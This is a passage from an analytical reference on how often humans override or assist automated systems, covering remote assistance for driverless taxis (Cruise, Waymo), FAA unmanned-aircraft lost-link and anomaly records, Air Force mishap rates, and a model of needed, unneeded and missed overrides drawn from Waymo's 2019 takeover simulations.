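Motional came closest to releasing data. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped cars around unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 the share was about 6%. Without totals, these percentages don't show whether the cars needed less help overall. Suppose there were 100 interactions over some distance in 2022, 90 about obstacles and 10 about other things. A 6% share in 2026 could mean that the total over the same distance fell to about 11, with the other 10 unchanged, or that the total stayed at 100 and interactions about other things rose from 10 to 94.

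### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, released figures on remote assistance only under pressure. In 2023 the *New York Times* reported that remote workers had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles (as cited in Michigan Public, 2023). Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, responded on the forum Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban settings. According to Gizmodo, the company later told CNBC that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles.

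Vogt's percentage and the company's mileage figure are consistent. At an assumed average of 12 miles per hour, a car covers four to five miles in 20 to 25 minutes, and 2–4% of that time is between 24 seconds and one minute. That is a plausible amount of time for an agent to look at a scene and respond.

It is less clear what the humans did in each session. The newspaper used the word "intervene," but a Cruise spokesperson said the cars often started sessions proactively. If agents contributed nothing in some of those sessions, humans affected the driving less often than once every four to five miles.

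Vogt also wrote that the rate was already so low that reducing it much further would save little money. A company's request rate therefore partly reflects what it pays its agents, because engineers have little reason to eliminate requests that cost almost nothing, even if the software could work without them.

Cruise's test drivers reported one disengagement per 8,303 miles between 2017 and 2019. Its remote assistance sessions in 2023 were at least 1,600 times as frequent. The cars, streets and years were different, but worse driving is very unlikely to explain such a large gap, so most of it must come from counting a different kind of event.

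### A ceiling from Waymo's staffing

Without a published request rate, an outsider can still calculate how many requests Waymo's agents could possibly answer. The inputs are Waymo's February 2026 figures of about 70 agents on duty and 4 million miles a week. A week has 168 hours, so

70 agents × 168 hours = 11,760 agent-hours a week

4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 agent-hours ≈ 340 miles per agent-hour.

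If each answered request took 30 seconds and the agents did nothing else, each agent could answer 120 an hour. The rate would then be at most one answered request per 2.8 miles or so (340 ÷ 120).

This calculation assumes that all 70 agents handle requests, including the team that deals with collisions. It also assumes that requests arrive evenly, day and night, and that agents spend no time on requests that the software resolves first. These assumptions all raise the ceiling, so the real rate of answered requests is probably well below one per 2.8 miles.

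The 30 seconds are a guess. Waymo has disclosed only that an answer arrives within "a matter of seconds" on average. The result changes a great deal with the time per request and with the share of their shift that agents spend answering:

| Time per answered request | Share of shift spent answering | Miles per answered request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100% | 0.9 |
| 30 seconds | 100% | 2.8 |
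| 30 seconds | 25% | 11 |
| 2 minutes | 100% | 11 |
| 2 minutes | 25% | 45 |

The staffing figures put a ceiling of one answer per 2.8 miles on Waymo's rate, or about 3.5 answers per ride at 400,000 rides a week. This rules out very little, because few people would have guessed a higher rate. The ceiling is also higher than Cruise's rate in 2023, so the staffing figures alone cannot show that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did.

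The number of remote assistance staff also gives no useful lower limit on how often vehicles need help, because a company could keep 70 people on duty mainly to be ready for a citywide power cut.

The ceiling applies only to requests that agents answer. If the software resolved four out of five requests by itself and agents answered the rest, one answer per 2.8 miles would mean a request roughly every half mile.

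The February figures are also getting old, and the ratio of agents to miles may have changed since then. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. Hubbard also found that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger, so rates per ride and per mile could give quite different impressions of the same fleet.

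### When the human gives the wrong answer

A remote agent's answer can also make things worse, although every answer has been counted as help so far. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), states that the software sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

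The car was acting correctly when it sent the question, and it broke the law after a human replied. In a log of requests, the event could easily look like a success because an agent answered and the car continued its trip. Anyone who counts answered requests as problems solved by humans would wrongly include this one.

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cited the school bus case as a reason to doubt them. The software's ability to reject advice probably depends on the type of advice. When an agent suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it, the software has good evidence against the suggestion. It had much less evidence in the school bus case, because it had requested the agent's help in identifying the signals that should have kept the vehicle waiting. If software mainly refers questions it can't resolve, it will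 be least able to detect an agent's mistakes on those questions.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had a U.S. driver's license or was looking at outdated images. A foreign license is an unlikely explanation because the agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents with foreign licenses work in the Philippines. Agents were not the only source of Waymo's problems with school buses. Austin's school district had reported multiple incidents since the start of the school year, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update a month earlier.

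A single case can't give an error rate unless we also know how many questions agents answered. But even a very low error rate could produce many mistakes in a large fleet. If Waymo's agents answered one request per 10 miles and got 99.9% of them right, they would give about 400 wrong answers over 4 million miles, or one week of the fleet's driving. Most of those mistakes would presumably be harmless, but a planner who expects remote staff to catch the software's errors should subtract the errors the staff introduce.

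### Stops that take a person to clear

The immobilizations that companies must now report to the California DMV are often a side effect of a safety feature. When the software can't continue safely, it puts the car into a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over or stopping with the hazard lights on. Aurora's trucks, for example, are designed to pull off the freeway or make another safe maneuver if a remote specialist doesn't respond.

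Stopping lowers the risk of a crash but can cause problems for other road users. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of such cases. San Francisco's transport agency complained in 2023 that driverless taxis had repeatedly stopped in travel lanes and blocked buses and streetcars. In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

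An immobilized car almost by definition needed human override, because it would have stayed stranded if nobody had intervened. Dividing the number of immobilizations by driverless miles should therefore give a reasonable estimate of how often cars get stuck in traffic and need a person to free them.

The reports will cover almost none of the other help that driverless cars receive. In the hypothetical fleet that sent 1,000 requests, at most the two retrievals would appear, and only if the cars had stopped in a travel lane. A car that waits at the curb for roadside staff would not count. The Austin school bus incident would not count even if it had happened in California, because the car wrongly started moving.

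A stop counts only if it requires "manual intervention," so the count also depends on how companies interpret that term. If they take it to mean a person physically at the car, they will leave out every stop that a remote agent clears, including long ones. A bill from the California Legislature's 2023–24 session would have avoided this problem by counting stops in a traffic lane when a car could not continue driving for a significant amount of time. A car that blocked a street for 20 minutes would probably have counted, regardless of who got it moving. But the bill might have missed the car at the Austin shooting, because the police officer moved it within three minutes.

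A high count can also come from a single fault. In 2023, around ten driverless taxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach neighborhood and blocked its narrow streets. If each had needed someone to move it, the incident would have counted as about ten immobilizations under the current rule, even though the cars probably stopped for the same reason.

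## What unmanned-aircraft records count

No one can reach an unmanned aircraft in flight to take over in person, as someone can with a stranded driverless taxi. Records of unmanned flights contain a lot about broken radio and network links and about crashes, but very little about pilots overruling software.

### Why "disengagement" has no exact counterpart in the air

Counting disengagements makes sense for a test car because the software is driving and the person in the seat can take over at any moment. On an unmanned aircraft, the software may not be flying, and a person may not always be able to take over.

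Many drones use a conventional autopilot to follow a route that a person programmed before takeoff. Skyward (2022), a drone company, described one set of such flights to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The aircraft spent 94.27% of their flight time in automatic modes, such as circling, holding position or flying to a point the pilot had chosen. A pilot who chooses a new point mid-flight hasn't overruled the autopilot, because the plan was the pilot's own. Time under manual control doesn't measure overrides either, because a pilot may simply prefer to land by hand. On other aircraft, a pilot flies throughout, so there is no software decision to overrule.

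Lost links are among the most commonly counted events in unmanned flight. When a drone loses its link, the software takes over from the human, the reverse of what happens when a car's software fails. The autopilot waits for a preset time and then carries out a preset procedure, such as returning to the launch site. The pilot can't override anything until the link comes back, so a count of lost links measures how often override was impossible, not how often it was needed.

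A day of test flights in Tennessee in March 2012 shows how hard it is to count overrides in the air. *First, Do No Harm* (Rosenkrans, 2015) quotes the report that Middle Tennessee State University sent to the FAA. After three normal flights, the university's aircraft lost its control link, waited ten seconds and landed itself. The crew tested the link on the ground for an hour and found nothing wrong. On the sixth flight the link failed three more times, the last time on final approach, before the pilot regained it and landed by hand. The aircraft therefore lost its link four times on two flights, but the day had either one override or none, depending on whether the manual landing counts when the pilot was making up for a bad connection rather than a bad decision by the autopilot.

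### Accident, incident, anomaly and lost link

The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Report User Guide* (2021, last updated October 2024) defines the main terms, which apply to any unmanned aircraft regardless of what software controls it.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accident | Someone dies or is seriously hurt, or an aircraft with an airworthiness certificate suffers substantial damage |
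| Incident | Any other event that affects or could affect safety, such as a fire in flight |
| Occurrence | An abnormal event that is neither of these, such as turning back |
| Anomaly | A lesser event that adversely affects the operation and either leads to a mitigation strategy or takes the aircraft outside its operational boundaries |
| Flyaway | The pilot cannot control the aircraft, and it is not flying in a predictable or planned way |

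The guide has no separate definition of a lost link. Operators report one when the control link drops "long enough to trigger a mitigation response," so the count depends on how long the aircraft is set to wait before responding. If one company sets its aircraft to respond after 5 seconds and another after 30, the first will report more lost links even if their radio networks are identical.

The definition of an accident has changed. In the FAA's older form, *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Report (Macro-free Version)*, substantial damage made a crash an accident only if the aircraft weighed at least 300 pounds. Now it does so only if the aircraft holds an airworthiness certificate. A certified 100-pound drone breaking apart in an empty field is an accident today but would not have been under the old definition. An accident count that spans the change mixes two kinds of event,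 as does a chart that joins California's old and new takeover reports.

The definition of an anomaly comes closest to covering overrides, because a mitigation strategy can involve "technology and/or procedures." An emergency landing therefore counts as a mitigation strategy whether a pilot orders it or an autopilot starts it. For only a few kinds of event, the FAA asks who acted. Operators state whether an automatic system or the pilot responded when an aircraft crossed its geofence (a virtual boundary around the permitted area), and whether a person triggered the flight termination system when it ended a flight. For a lost link, the FAA asks how often it happened, how long the longest interruption lasted and what the aircraft did.

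An analyst could extract a partial count of human interventions from the forms. The count would miss many interventions that came too late, because an event that becomes an accident or incident no longer counts as an anomaly. It would also miss anomalies that operators reported to a separate, confidential aviation safety program instead, which the FAA allows.

The forms also provide no denominator, since operators submit a form only for flights on which an anomaly occurred. The older version, which the FAA designed for companies in two of its partnership programs, refers to monthly flight reports that could supply the denominator. Anyone with access to both the forms and the monthly reports could calculate an anomaly rate, but it would still mix human interventions with automatic ones.

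### What public agencies reported from 2009 to 2014

The FAA has published one dataset that does have a denominator. From October 2009 to September 2014, it collected totals from the universities, police forces and government agencies that it had authorized to fly unmanned aircraft. The figures that Rosenkrans reproduces add up to 18,645 flights, 8,447 flight hours, 72 lost links and 52 accidents. The lost-link rate was

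72 ÷ 8,447 hours ≈ 8.5 per 1,000 hours, or one every 117 hours

72 ÷ 18,645 flights ≈ 3.9 per 1,000 flights, or one every 259 flights.

The agencies also logged 12,059 hours of ground station time, which an analyst could easily mistake for flight time. State and local agencies ran their stations for 758 hours but flew for only 16 hours. Dividing by station hours would lower the lost-link rate to about 6 per 1,000 hours, even though the links were no more reliable.

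Four groups did most of the flying:

| Group | Flights | Flight hours | Lost links | Per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture | 9,339 | 4,227 | 36 | 8.5 |
| Universities | 4,228 | 1,693 | 13 | 7.7 |
| NASA | 2,499 | 1,664 | 21 | 12.6 |
| Law enforcement | 2,013 | 582 | None listed | – |

At the overall rate, the police and the FBI should have had about five lost links. They may have flown close to their ground stations, or they may not have reported links that came back. NASA's high rate could likewise result from better record-keeping.

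These totals have no category for pilot intervention, but agencies also sent the FAA written accounts of 104 accidents and incidents, some of which describe overrides. In April 2012, a research aircraft from the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology started receiving bad position data. The pilot tried to recover it, failed, and flew it into a mountainside to prevent a flyaway. In 2011, a Miami-Dade police pilot shut down the engine of a drone that had lost its GPS signal and was drifting toward trees at the edge of the test area.

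Other overrides failed. Over Port Angeles, Washington, an operator ordered an unmanned aircraft to descend to avoid a light airplane, and the unmanned aircraft hit trees. In Kansas, faulty ground station software made an aircraft descend from 500 feet, and the observer didn't tell the pilot how low it was until it had reached 150 feet, too late to prevent a hard landing. Police in Arlington, Texas, activated the lost-link procedure on a drone that was sliding backward, but it did not respond and broke apart on impact.

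These accounts show that people can identify overrides in aviation records by reading the narratives. But most of the accounts exist because an aircraft crashed or nearly did. If the aircraft over Port Angeles had cleared the trees, the operator's command would probably not have been recorded.

NASA researchers tried to collect some of the missing successes by holding focus groups with 23 experienced pilots of unmanned aircraft (Hobbs, Cardoza and Null, 2016, *C2-Related Incidents Reported by UAS Pilots*). They asked about incidents that had revealed a flaw in the system and ones in which the human had helped to save the situation or the mission. The pilots described 90 incidents, including interference on the radio link and accidental transfers of control. Unlike a table of lost links, a pilot's account can show who intervened and why. But the pilots worked from memory and left out anything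 they couldn't make public. There is also no figure for the hours they had flown, so the 90 incidents can't be converted into a rate.

### NASA's 2017 test campaign

Instrument logs don't depend on people remembering to report an event. In May and June 2017, NASA tested a traffic management system for small drones at six FAA test sites, in Alaska, Nevada, New York, North Dakota, Texas and Virginia. In *Initial Approach to Collect Small Unmanned Aircraft System Off-nominal Operational Situations Data*, Jung, Drew and colleagues used the aircraft's own data to look for "off-nominal" events, meaning departures from normal operation. The test teams had submitted more than 1,700 flight plans, but many were for ground tests and trial runs. After filtering, 118 flights remained.

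The researchers counted a loss of navigation when an aircraft tracked six or fewer GPS satellites for at least ten seconds, which happened on 2 of the 118 flights (1.7%). They counted a lost link when the radio signal reaching the aircraft stayed at or below a set strength for more than ten seconds, which happened on 4 of 47 flights (8.5%). A flight could meet either definition without anything going wrong with the flight itself.

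The other 71 flights had no data on signal strength. The true share of flights that lost the link could therefore be anywhere from 4 of 118 (3.4%), if none of those 71 did, to 75 of 118 (64%), if all of them did. The true figure is probably much closer to the lower end, but Jung and colleagues suspected that some operators weren't monitoring their links, and those operators may have had worse links than the rest. The flights were also in easy conditions for radio contact, with the aircraft less than a mile from their ground stations and in clear view of them.

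NASA also asked crews to fill in a voluntary form after any loss of control, communication or navigation, and received 15 usable reports. Crews listed 13 actions and results: three landings in place, two returns to base, two terminated flights, one ground impact and five marked "other." Either a pilot or the autopilot could have initiated any of the landings, and the published totals don't distinguish the two. So the campaign has a denominator for navigation and link problems, but it can't provide an override rate.

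### A worked example: 165 hours on a cellular link

Skyward's report to the FAA covers flights in Florida, California and Missouri in December 2021 and January 2022. Pilots controlled small fixed-wing aircraft through Verizon's cellular network. Skyward counted 274 flights and 165 flight hours, and 244 of the flights had data. The aircraft had a full command link 98.22% of the time.

That percentage sounds like a measure of reliability, but it gives no count of interruptions. The missing time is

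1.78% × 165 hours ≈ 2.9 hours ≈ 10,600 seconds.

Each aircraft was set to declare a lost link after ten seconds without contact. The same 10,600 seconds could have produced very different numbers of lost links:

| Length of each interruption | Interruptions | Lost links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | About 10,600 | 0 |
| 9 seconds | About 1,200 | 0 |
| 38 seconds | About 280 | About 280 |
| 10 minutes | About 18 | About 18 |

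The 38 seconds in the table is roughly how long an aircraft took to rejoin the network after losing its connection, based on two cases. According to the logs, the aircraft began an automatic return or landing on 13 of the 244 flights (5.3%), or once every 12.7 hours. Thirteen interruptions of 38 seconds would account for only about 5% of the missing time. The rest must have come from gaps too short to trigger a return, or from a few very long ones.

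Some of the 13 events may have been provoked, because pilots sometimes flew back into areas where an aircraft had lost its link to see whether it would happen again. In one case, the crew had let the ground radio's battery run out. The 98.22% figure, by contrast, excludes flights that Skyward deliberately sent through known gaps in coverage.

Many more events may have occurred on the 30 flights without data. The 165 hours come from the logs, and the average logged flight lasted about 40 minutes, so the flights without data probably added around 20 hours. Many of them took place at a softball field in Kansas City, where the crew was flying a new type of aircraft for the first time and only 12 of the 24 flights had proper logs. Pilots there reported 12 automatic returns that Skyward couldn't verify for lack of data, though it did analyze four logs. It is unclear from Skyward's wording whether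 those four are among the 12, so the total for the campaign could be 21 or 25 instead of 13. Pilots in Florida reported another seven that the logs did not confirm.

Twenty-five returns in roughly 185 hours would be one every 7.4 hours, compared with one every 12.7 hours in the logged flights. The percentage of time with a full link would hardly change, even though the number of lost links would nearly double. Even if the aircraft had a link for only 90% of the 20 missing hours, the overall figure would fall from 98.2% to 97.3%.

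Even with a full link, a pilot may not be able to override the aircraft in time. A message usually took 0.43 seconds to travel from the aircraft to the ground station and back, but 1% took about two seconds or more, and the slowest took almost 20. At its average cruising speed of 14 meters per second, the aircraft flies 28 meters in two seconds.

The report describes some real attempts at override but doesn't count them. Skyward says that in "a few instances" pilots switched from the cellular network to Wi-Fi to take control. One did this on December 18 after the cellular link failed, then switched back and continued the flight. On December 31, another pilot needed to override an aircraft that had lost its link directly overhead. The pilot tried several times to switch to Wi-Fi but couldn't take control. The aircraft flew out of sight, and the crew found it in a wooded area up to half a mile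 away.

### Why the lost-link rates differ so much

The three American datasets give lost-link rates that differ by a factor of more than 20:

| Dataset | Lost links | Flights | Per 100 flights | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA totals, 2009–2014 | 72 | 18,645 | 0.4 | An agency reported a lost link |
| Skyward | 13 | 244 | 5.3 | The aircraft began an automatic return or landing |
| Jung and colleagues | 4 | 47 | 8.5 | A weak signal for more than ten seconds |

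The aircraft, distances and networks differed, but how events were counted probably matters at least as much. Logs record every event that meets a definition, while agencies report only those that someone noticed and considered worth reporting. Signal strength is also an uncertain guide to whether an aircraft can be controlled. Skyward's aircraft had good radio conditions, by its own criteria, only half the time, but they kept a full command link 98% of the time.

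### Air Force mishap rates

The US Air Force has flown large unmanned aircraft long enough to express crashes as a rate per 100,000 flight hours. It calls the most serious events Class A mishaps. According to *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018), an event at the time counted as Class A if it involved direct costs of at least $2 million, the loss of an aircraft, a death or a permanent total disability.

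In the five years to fiscal year 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 MQ-1 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 U-2 spy planes and 1.6 A-10 attack aircraft. Jaussi and Hoffmann object that this comparison ignores how mature each aircraft was. Mishap rates tend to fall as a type of aircraft accumulates hours, and the Predator had flown about 141,000 hours by the end of the period, while the A-10 had flown more than 4 million. They instead compared the early Class A mishap rate of the MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, with the early rates of several crewed aircraft.

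The small number of losses is another reason for caution. The flight hours imply that the Air Force lost 17 or 18 Predators and nine A-10s, but only about two U-2s. One more crash would have raised the U-2's rate from 3.0 to about 4.6.

These rates have an excellent denominator but don't measure overrides. A pilot and a sensor operator flew each Predator from a ground station, so investigators asked whether the crew had made a mistake rather than whether it had taken over from software. Findings vary widely among the studies Jaussi and Hoffmann review. Human factors played a part in 67% of 15 Predator mishaps between 1999 and 2003, and human error played a part in 42% of 52 Predator and Reaper mishaps between 2004 and 2012. A study that included near misses found crew failures in about half of 95 events.

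The studies count the times a crew contributed to a mishap or a near miss, but nobody counted the routine flights on which a crew corrected a problem early. Software would have to handle those problems too, so the studies don't show that removing the crew would prevent around half of the crashes.

### Tests of learned flight control

None of these datasets identifies flights on which a trained model controlled the aircraft. Skyward's aircraft used ordinary autopilots, and the failures it investigated involved cellular reception, a flat battery and a worn tail part. The lost-link and crash rates may help estimate how often equipment and connections fail, but they contain almost no information about how often a trained model makes a bad decision.

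A test with a safety pilot in the cockpit can provide that information, because the pilot can take over without a link, as a test driver does. In 2023, the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) let software trained by machine learning fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots aboard had not needed to switch the software off during the dogfights.

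That is a takeover count of zero. Calculating a rate also requires the number of dogfights or the hours flown, and even then the true rate may be above zero. Dogfights are also a narrow operating domain. Safety pilots in a planned exercise expect violent maneuvers, so they may tolerate flying that would make a pilot carrying passengers take over at once.

An uncrewed combat aircraft has no one aboard to take over, so its nearest equivalent to a disengagement is a command from the ground that replaces the software's decision. A log of these commands would be useful as a base rate only if it separated corrections of the software from ordinary changes of mission. It would also need to record when the link was down, because the supervisor couldn't override the software during those periods.

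### What the FAA's Part 108 would add

Commercial drones may soon produce far more data under Part 108, the pending rule on routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA proposed the rule in August 2025, and according to Ryan, the law required it to issue the final version by December 7, 2026. The agency submitted that version for review in July, but its contents were not yet public then (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The duties described here are those in the proposal, and the final rule may differ.

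The proposal would change what a human does during a flight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight") describes "flight coordinators" at larger operators, who would oversee the aircraft and intervene if safety requires it, but would not need a pilot certificate. The FAA reasons, in a passage of the proposal quoted in DroneXL's *new faa drone rules part 108 explained* (2025), that pilot certification doesn't suit the kind of aircraft it has in mind because growing autonomy changes the pilot's role.

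Many operators disagreed. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the public comments, reports that coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system instead of flying the aircraft. Commenters argued that this would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground operations that rely on skilled pilots. They have a point about emergencies in which a faulty autopilot can't carry out a command to land. But the proposal would remove only manual flying, and a coordinator could still override the automation in other ways, such as by ordering a drone to turn back.

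It would also make those overrides somewhat easier to count, because operators would have to report each drone's total flight hours. They would also have to report unplanned or precautionary landings, losses of control or communication, malfunctions that lead to flights into unauthorized areas, and any operation that causes more than $500 in property damage. With both events and hours, the FAA could calculate industry-wide lost-link rates, which it cannot do from its anomaly forms.

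The FAA's summary of the reporting duties does not include interventions by flight coordinators. Suppose a delivery company flies 50,000 hours in a year and reports 100 losses of communication and 60 precautionary landings. The FAA could calculate rates of 2 losses of communication and 1.2 precautionary landings per 1,000 hours, but it could not tell how many of the landings a coordinator had ordered and how many the software had started. If a coordinator made a drone wait while a helicopter passed and then let it continue, the company would have nothing to report, even if the drone would otherwise have flown into the helicopter's path.

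The FAA could close much of this gap by asking who initiated each unplanned landing. It already asks operators that question on the anomaly form when a flight termination system deploys.

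## Overrides that were needed, unneeded or missed

How many of a fleet's overrides count as needed depends on which outcomes the driver is there to prevent.

### Needed to prevent what?

Suppose the drivers of a test fleet override the system 50 times in 100,000 miles. Engineers review every case and conclude that without the override, one car would have hit something, three would have broken a traffic law without hitting anything, two would have got stuck, and the other 44 would have carried on safely.

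| Bad outcome | Needed overrides | Share of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 2% |
| Collision or traffic violation | 4 | 8% |
| Collision, violation or stranded vehicle | 6 | 12% |

All of these shares are correct, but they suit different purposes. A regulator who cares mainly about injuries might use 2%, while a company that plans to remove the drivers should use 12%, because it would have to handle all six cases without them.

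The definition of "stranded" also needs a time limit, because a car waiting behind a delivery van might move off after a minute or be stuck for an hour.

Some overrides meant to avoid one collision lead to another. One of Uber's test drivers took control and steered away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane, but hit a parked car, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The override may still have prevented a much worse collision.

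### Four cases and one equation

Once the outcome is fixed, there are four possibilities:

| | Driver overrides in time | Driver does not override in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Override needed** | Caught | Missed |
| **Override not needed** | Unneeded override | Ordinary driving |

A takeover log mixes needed overrides with unneeded ones. Missed overrides have to be found elsewhere, usually in crash reports, and only some crashes qualify. In May 2026, for example, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin that happened while Avride's driving system was engaged. To count any of them as a missed override, an analyst would have to know that someone was in a position to take over and had time to do so.

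The recorded override rate is the sum of the two kinds of override in the log:

r = h·s + f

Here r is the recorded rate, h is the rate of situations that need an override, s is the share of those that the driver catches in time, and f is the rate of unneeded overrides. The rate of missed overrides is h × (1 − s), which does not contribute to r.

The invented fleet from the start of this reference had 20 overrides in 100,000 miles. Four were needed, and its drivers missed one other situation that needed an override. So h is 0.05 per 1,000 miles, s is 0.8 and f is 0.16 per 1,000 miles. This gives an override rate of 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.16 = 0.2 per 1,000 miles, which matches the rate calculated earlier.

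Takeovers that come too late to help count as missed, so an analyst should take them out of r before using the equation.

With only r to go on, there is one equation and three unknowns. All of these fleets have a recorded rate of 0.5 per 1,000 miles:

| Fleet | h per 1,000 miles | s | f per 1,000 miles | Missed per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, cautious drivers | 0.067 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.7 |
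| Poor software, attentive drivers | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Worse software, inattentive drivers | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 60 |

Neither f nor the rate of caught situations can exceed the recorded rate of 0.5, but h can, because the drivers could be missing any number of situations.

### From a recorded rate to a rate of need

Estimating h takes two more numbers: the share of recorded overrides that were needed, and s. Then

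h = r × share needed ÷ s.

For the fleet with 50 overrides, r is 0.5 per 1,000 miles, and 12% of the overrides were needed under the broadest outcome. If the drivers caught 90% of the situations that called for them,

h = 0.5 × 0.12 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.067 per 1,000 miles,

or one situation every 15,000 miles. Unneeded overrides make up the remaining 0.44 per 1,000 miles.

Both added numbers are uncertain in practice. The table shows h per 1,000 miles for other values, with r held at 0.5:

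| Share needed | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 12% | 0.120 | 0.067 | 0.061 |
| 30% | 0.300 | 0.167 | 0.152 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 30, mostly because they use different values for the share of overrides that were needed. Raising s from 0.9 to 0.99 hardly changes h, so a rough guess that drivers make most of the needed overrides is enough to estimate the rate of need. Estimating missed overrides requires a much more precise value of s. If 12% of overrides were needed, drivers miss about 0.67 situations per 100,000 miles when s is 0.9 and 0.06 when s is 0.99.

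The value of s also determines how much a company risks by removing the driver. Bad outcomes would rise from h × (1 − s) to h, which is tenfold if s is 0.9 and a hundredfold if it is 0.99. A good safety record with excellent drivers on board is therefore weak evidence of how safe the cars would be without them.

### Who judges the share needed

The easiest way to judge whether an override was needed is to ask the driver. After each takeover, a tablet in Uber's test cars showed two icons for ten seconds. The driver was supposed to press "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous and "Autonomy" if it had not, which usually meant that the software had done something odd. The answers are immediate, but they record only how dangerous the situation seemed to the driver.

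Researchers can instead review recordings. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems. They excluded unclear cases and takeovers in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. The excluded takeovers, about 62% of the total, were of little use for judging the software.

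Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical cases. These form a separate set, so dividing 749 by 6,206 (12%) or by all 16,446 (under 5%) does not give a reliable share of takeovers that were needed. The screening for that set also looked for strong responses by the driver, among other signs of danger, so a nervous driver who brakes hard for nothing can make an unneeded override look critical.

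### Waymo's replay of its 2019 takeovers

Whether an override was needed can be judged from what happened next if nobody intervened. But if the driver did intervene, someone has to reconstruct what the software would have done otherwise, which is called counterfactual simulation.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, published the results of doing this for a whole fleet. Their data cover 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators in the driver's seat, plus 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. Waymo processed each disengagement as follows:

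1. Engineers gave a simulator the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with what its sensors had recorded.
2. They let the driving software carry on in simulation for a few seconds. They used the version that had been running in the car, because Waymo had since learned from these same events and a newer version would have had an unfair advantage.
3. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.
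4. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would try to avoid a collision, including a reaction time and limits on braking and swerving.
5. If the two still touched, they estimated how severe the contact would have been from the speed, the angle and what the car had hit.

The fourth step is needed because other people react to what a car does. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds back up, so the driver behind never needs to brake. If a simulation let the Waymo car keep slowing while the car behind followed its recorded path, the two would collide. In reality, the driver behind would probably have slowed too.

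The study reports 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated:

| Expected severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| Airbag deployed in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |

In two of the 29 simulated contacts, the operator took over but the real car still hit or was hit by something. Waymo counted the simulated versions because their predicted impacts were worse. The operators therefore prevented 27 contacts, or one every 226,000 miles. If the stated outcome is a deployed airbag, the simulation produced only five cases, or one every 1.2 million miles. If it is a severe injury, no override was needed.

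More than 99.9% of the disengagements led to no simulated contact. Schwall and colleagues do not give the total number of disengagements, but if the 29 simulated contacts were less than 0.1% of it, there were more than 29,000, or at least one every 210 miles. Waymo's reports to California for 2017 to 2019 average one every 12,099 miles. The states and years differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the Phoenix study counted every time the automated mode ended, for any reason.

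The share of overrides that were needed was below 0.1% in Phoenix and 12% in the invented fleet. The Phoenix share comes from a very broad definition of an override and a narrow definition of a bad outcome, so the difference is not evidence that Waymo's operators were more than a hundred times as quick to intervene. A share from one company's review can be multiplied by another company's override rate only if both definitions match.

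Waymo also listed every actual contact, so its figures put limits on s. There were 20 contacts, including the two that followed a takeover, and one happened with nobody in the driver's seat. If the operators could have prevented all of the other 19, they caught 27 of 46 situations, and s was 0.59. But in 13 of those 19, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and an operator could probably have done little about most of them. Leaving out all 13 gives at most six missed situations, so s was at least 27 ÷ 33, or 0.82. With those 13 excluded, an override was needed to prevent a contact once every 185,000 to 226,000 miles.

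Few companies publish enough data for this calculation. It also works only for outcomes that are always recorded. Waymo did not report how many traffic violations its operators prevented or failed to prevent.

### How far to trust a simulated contact

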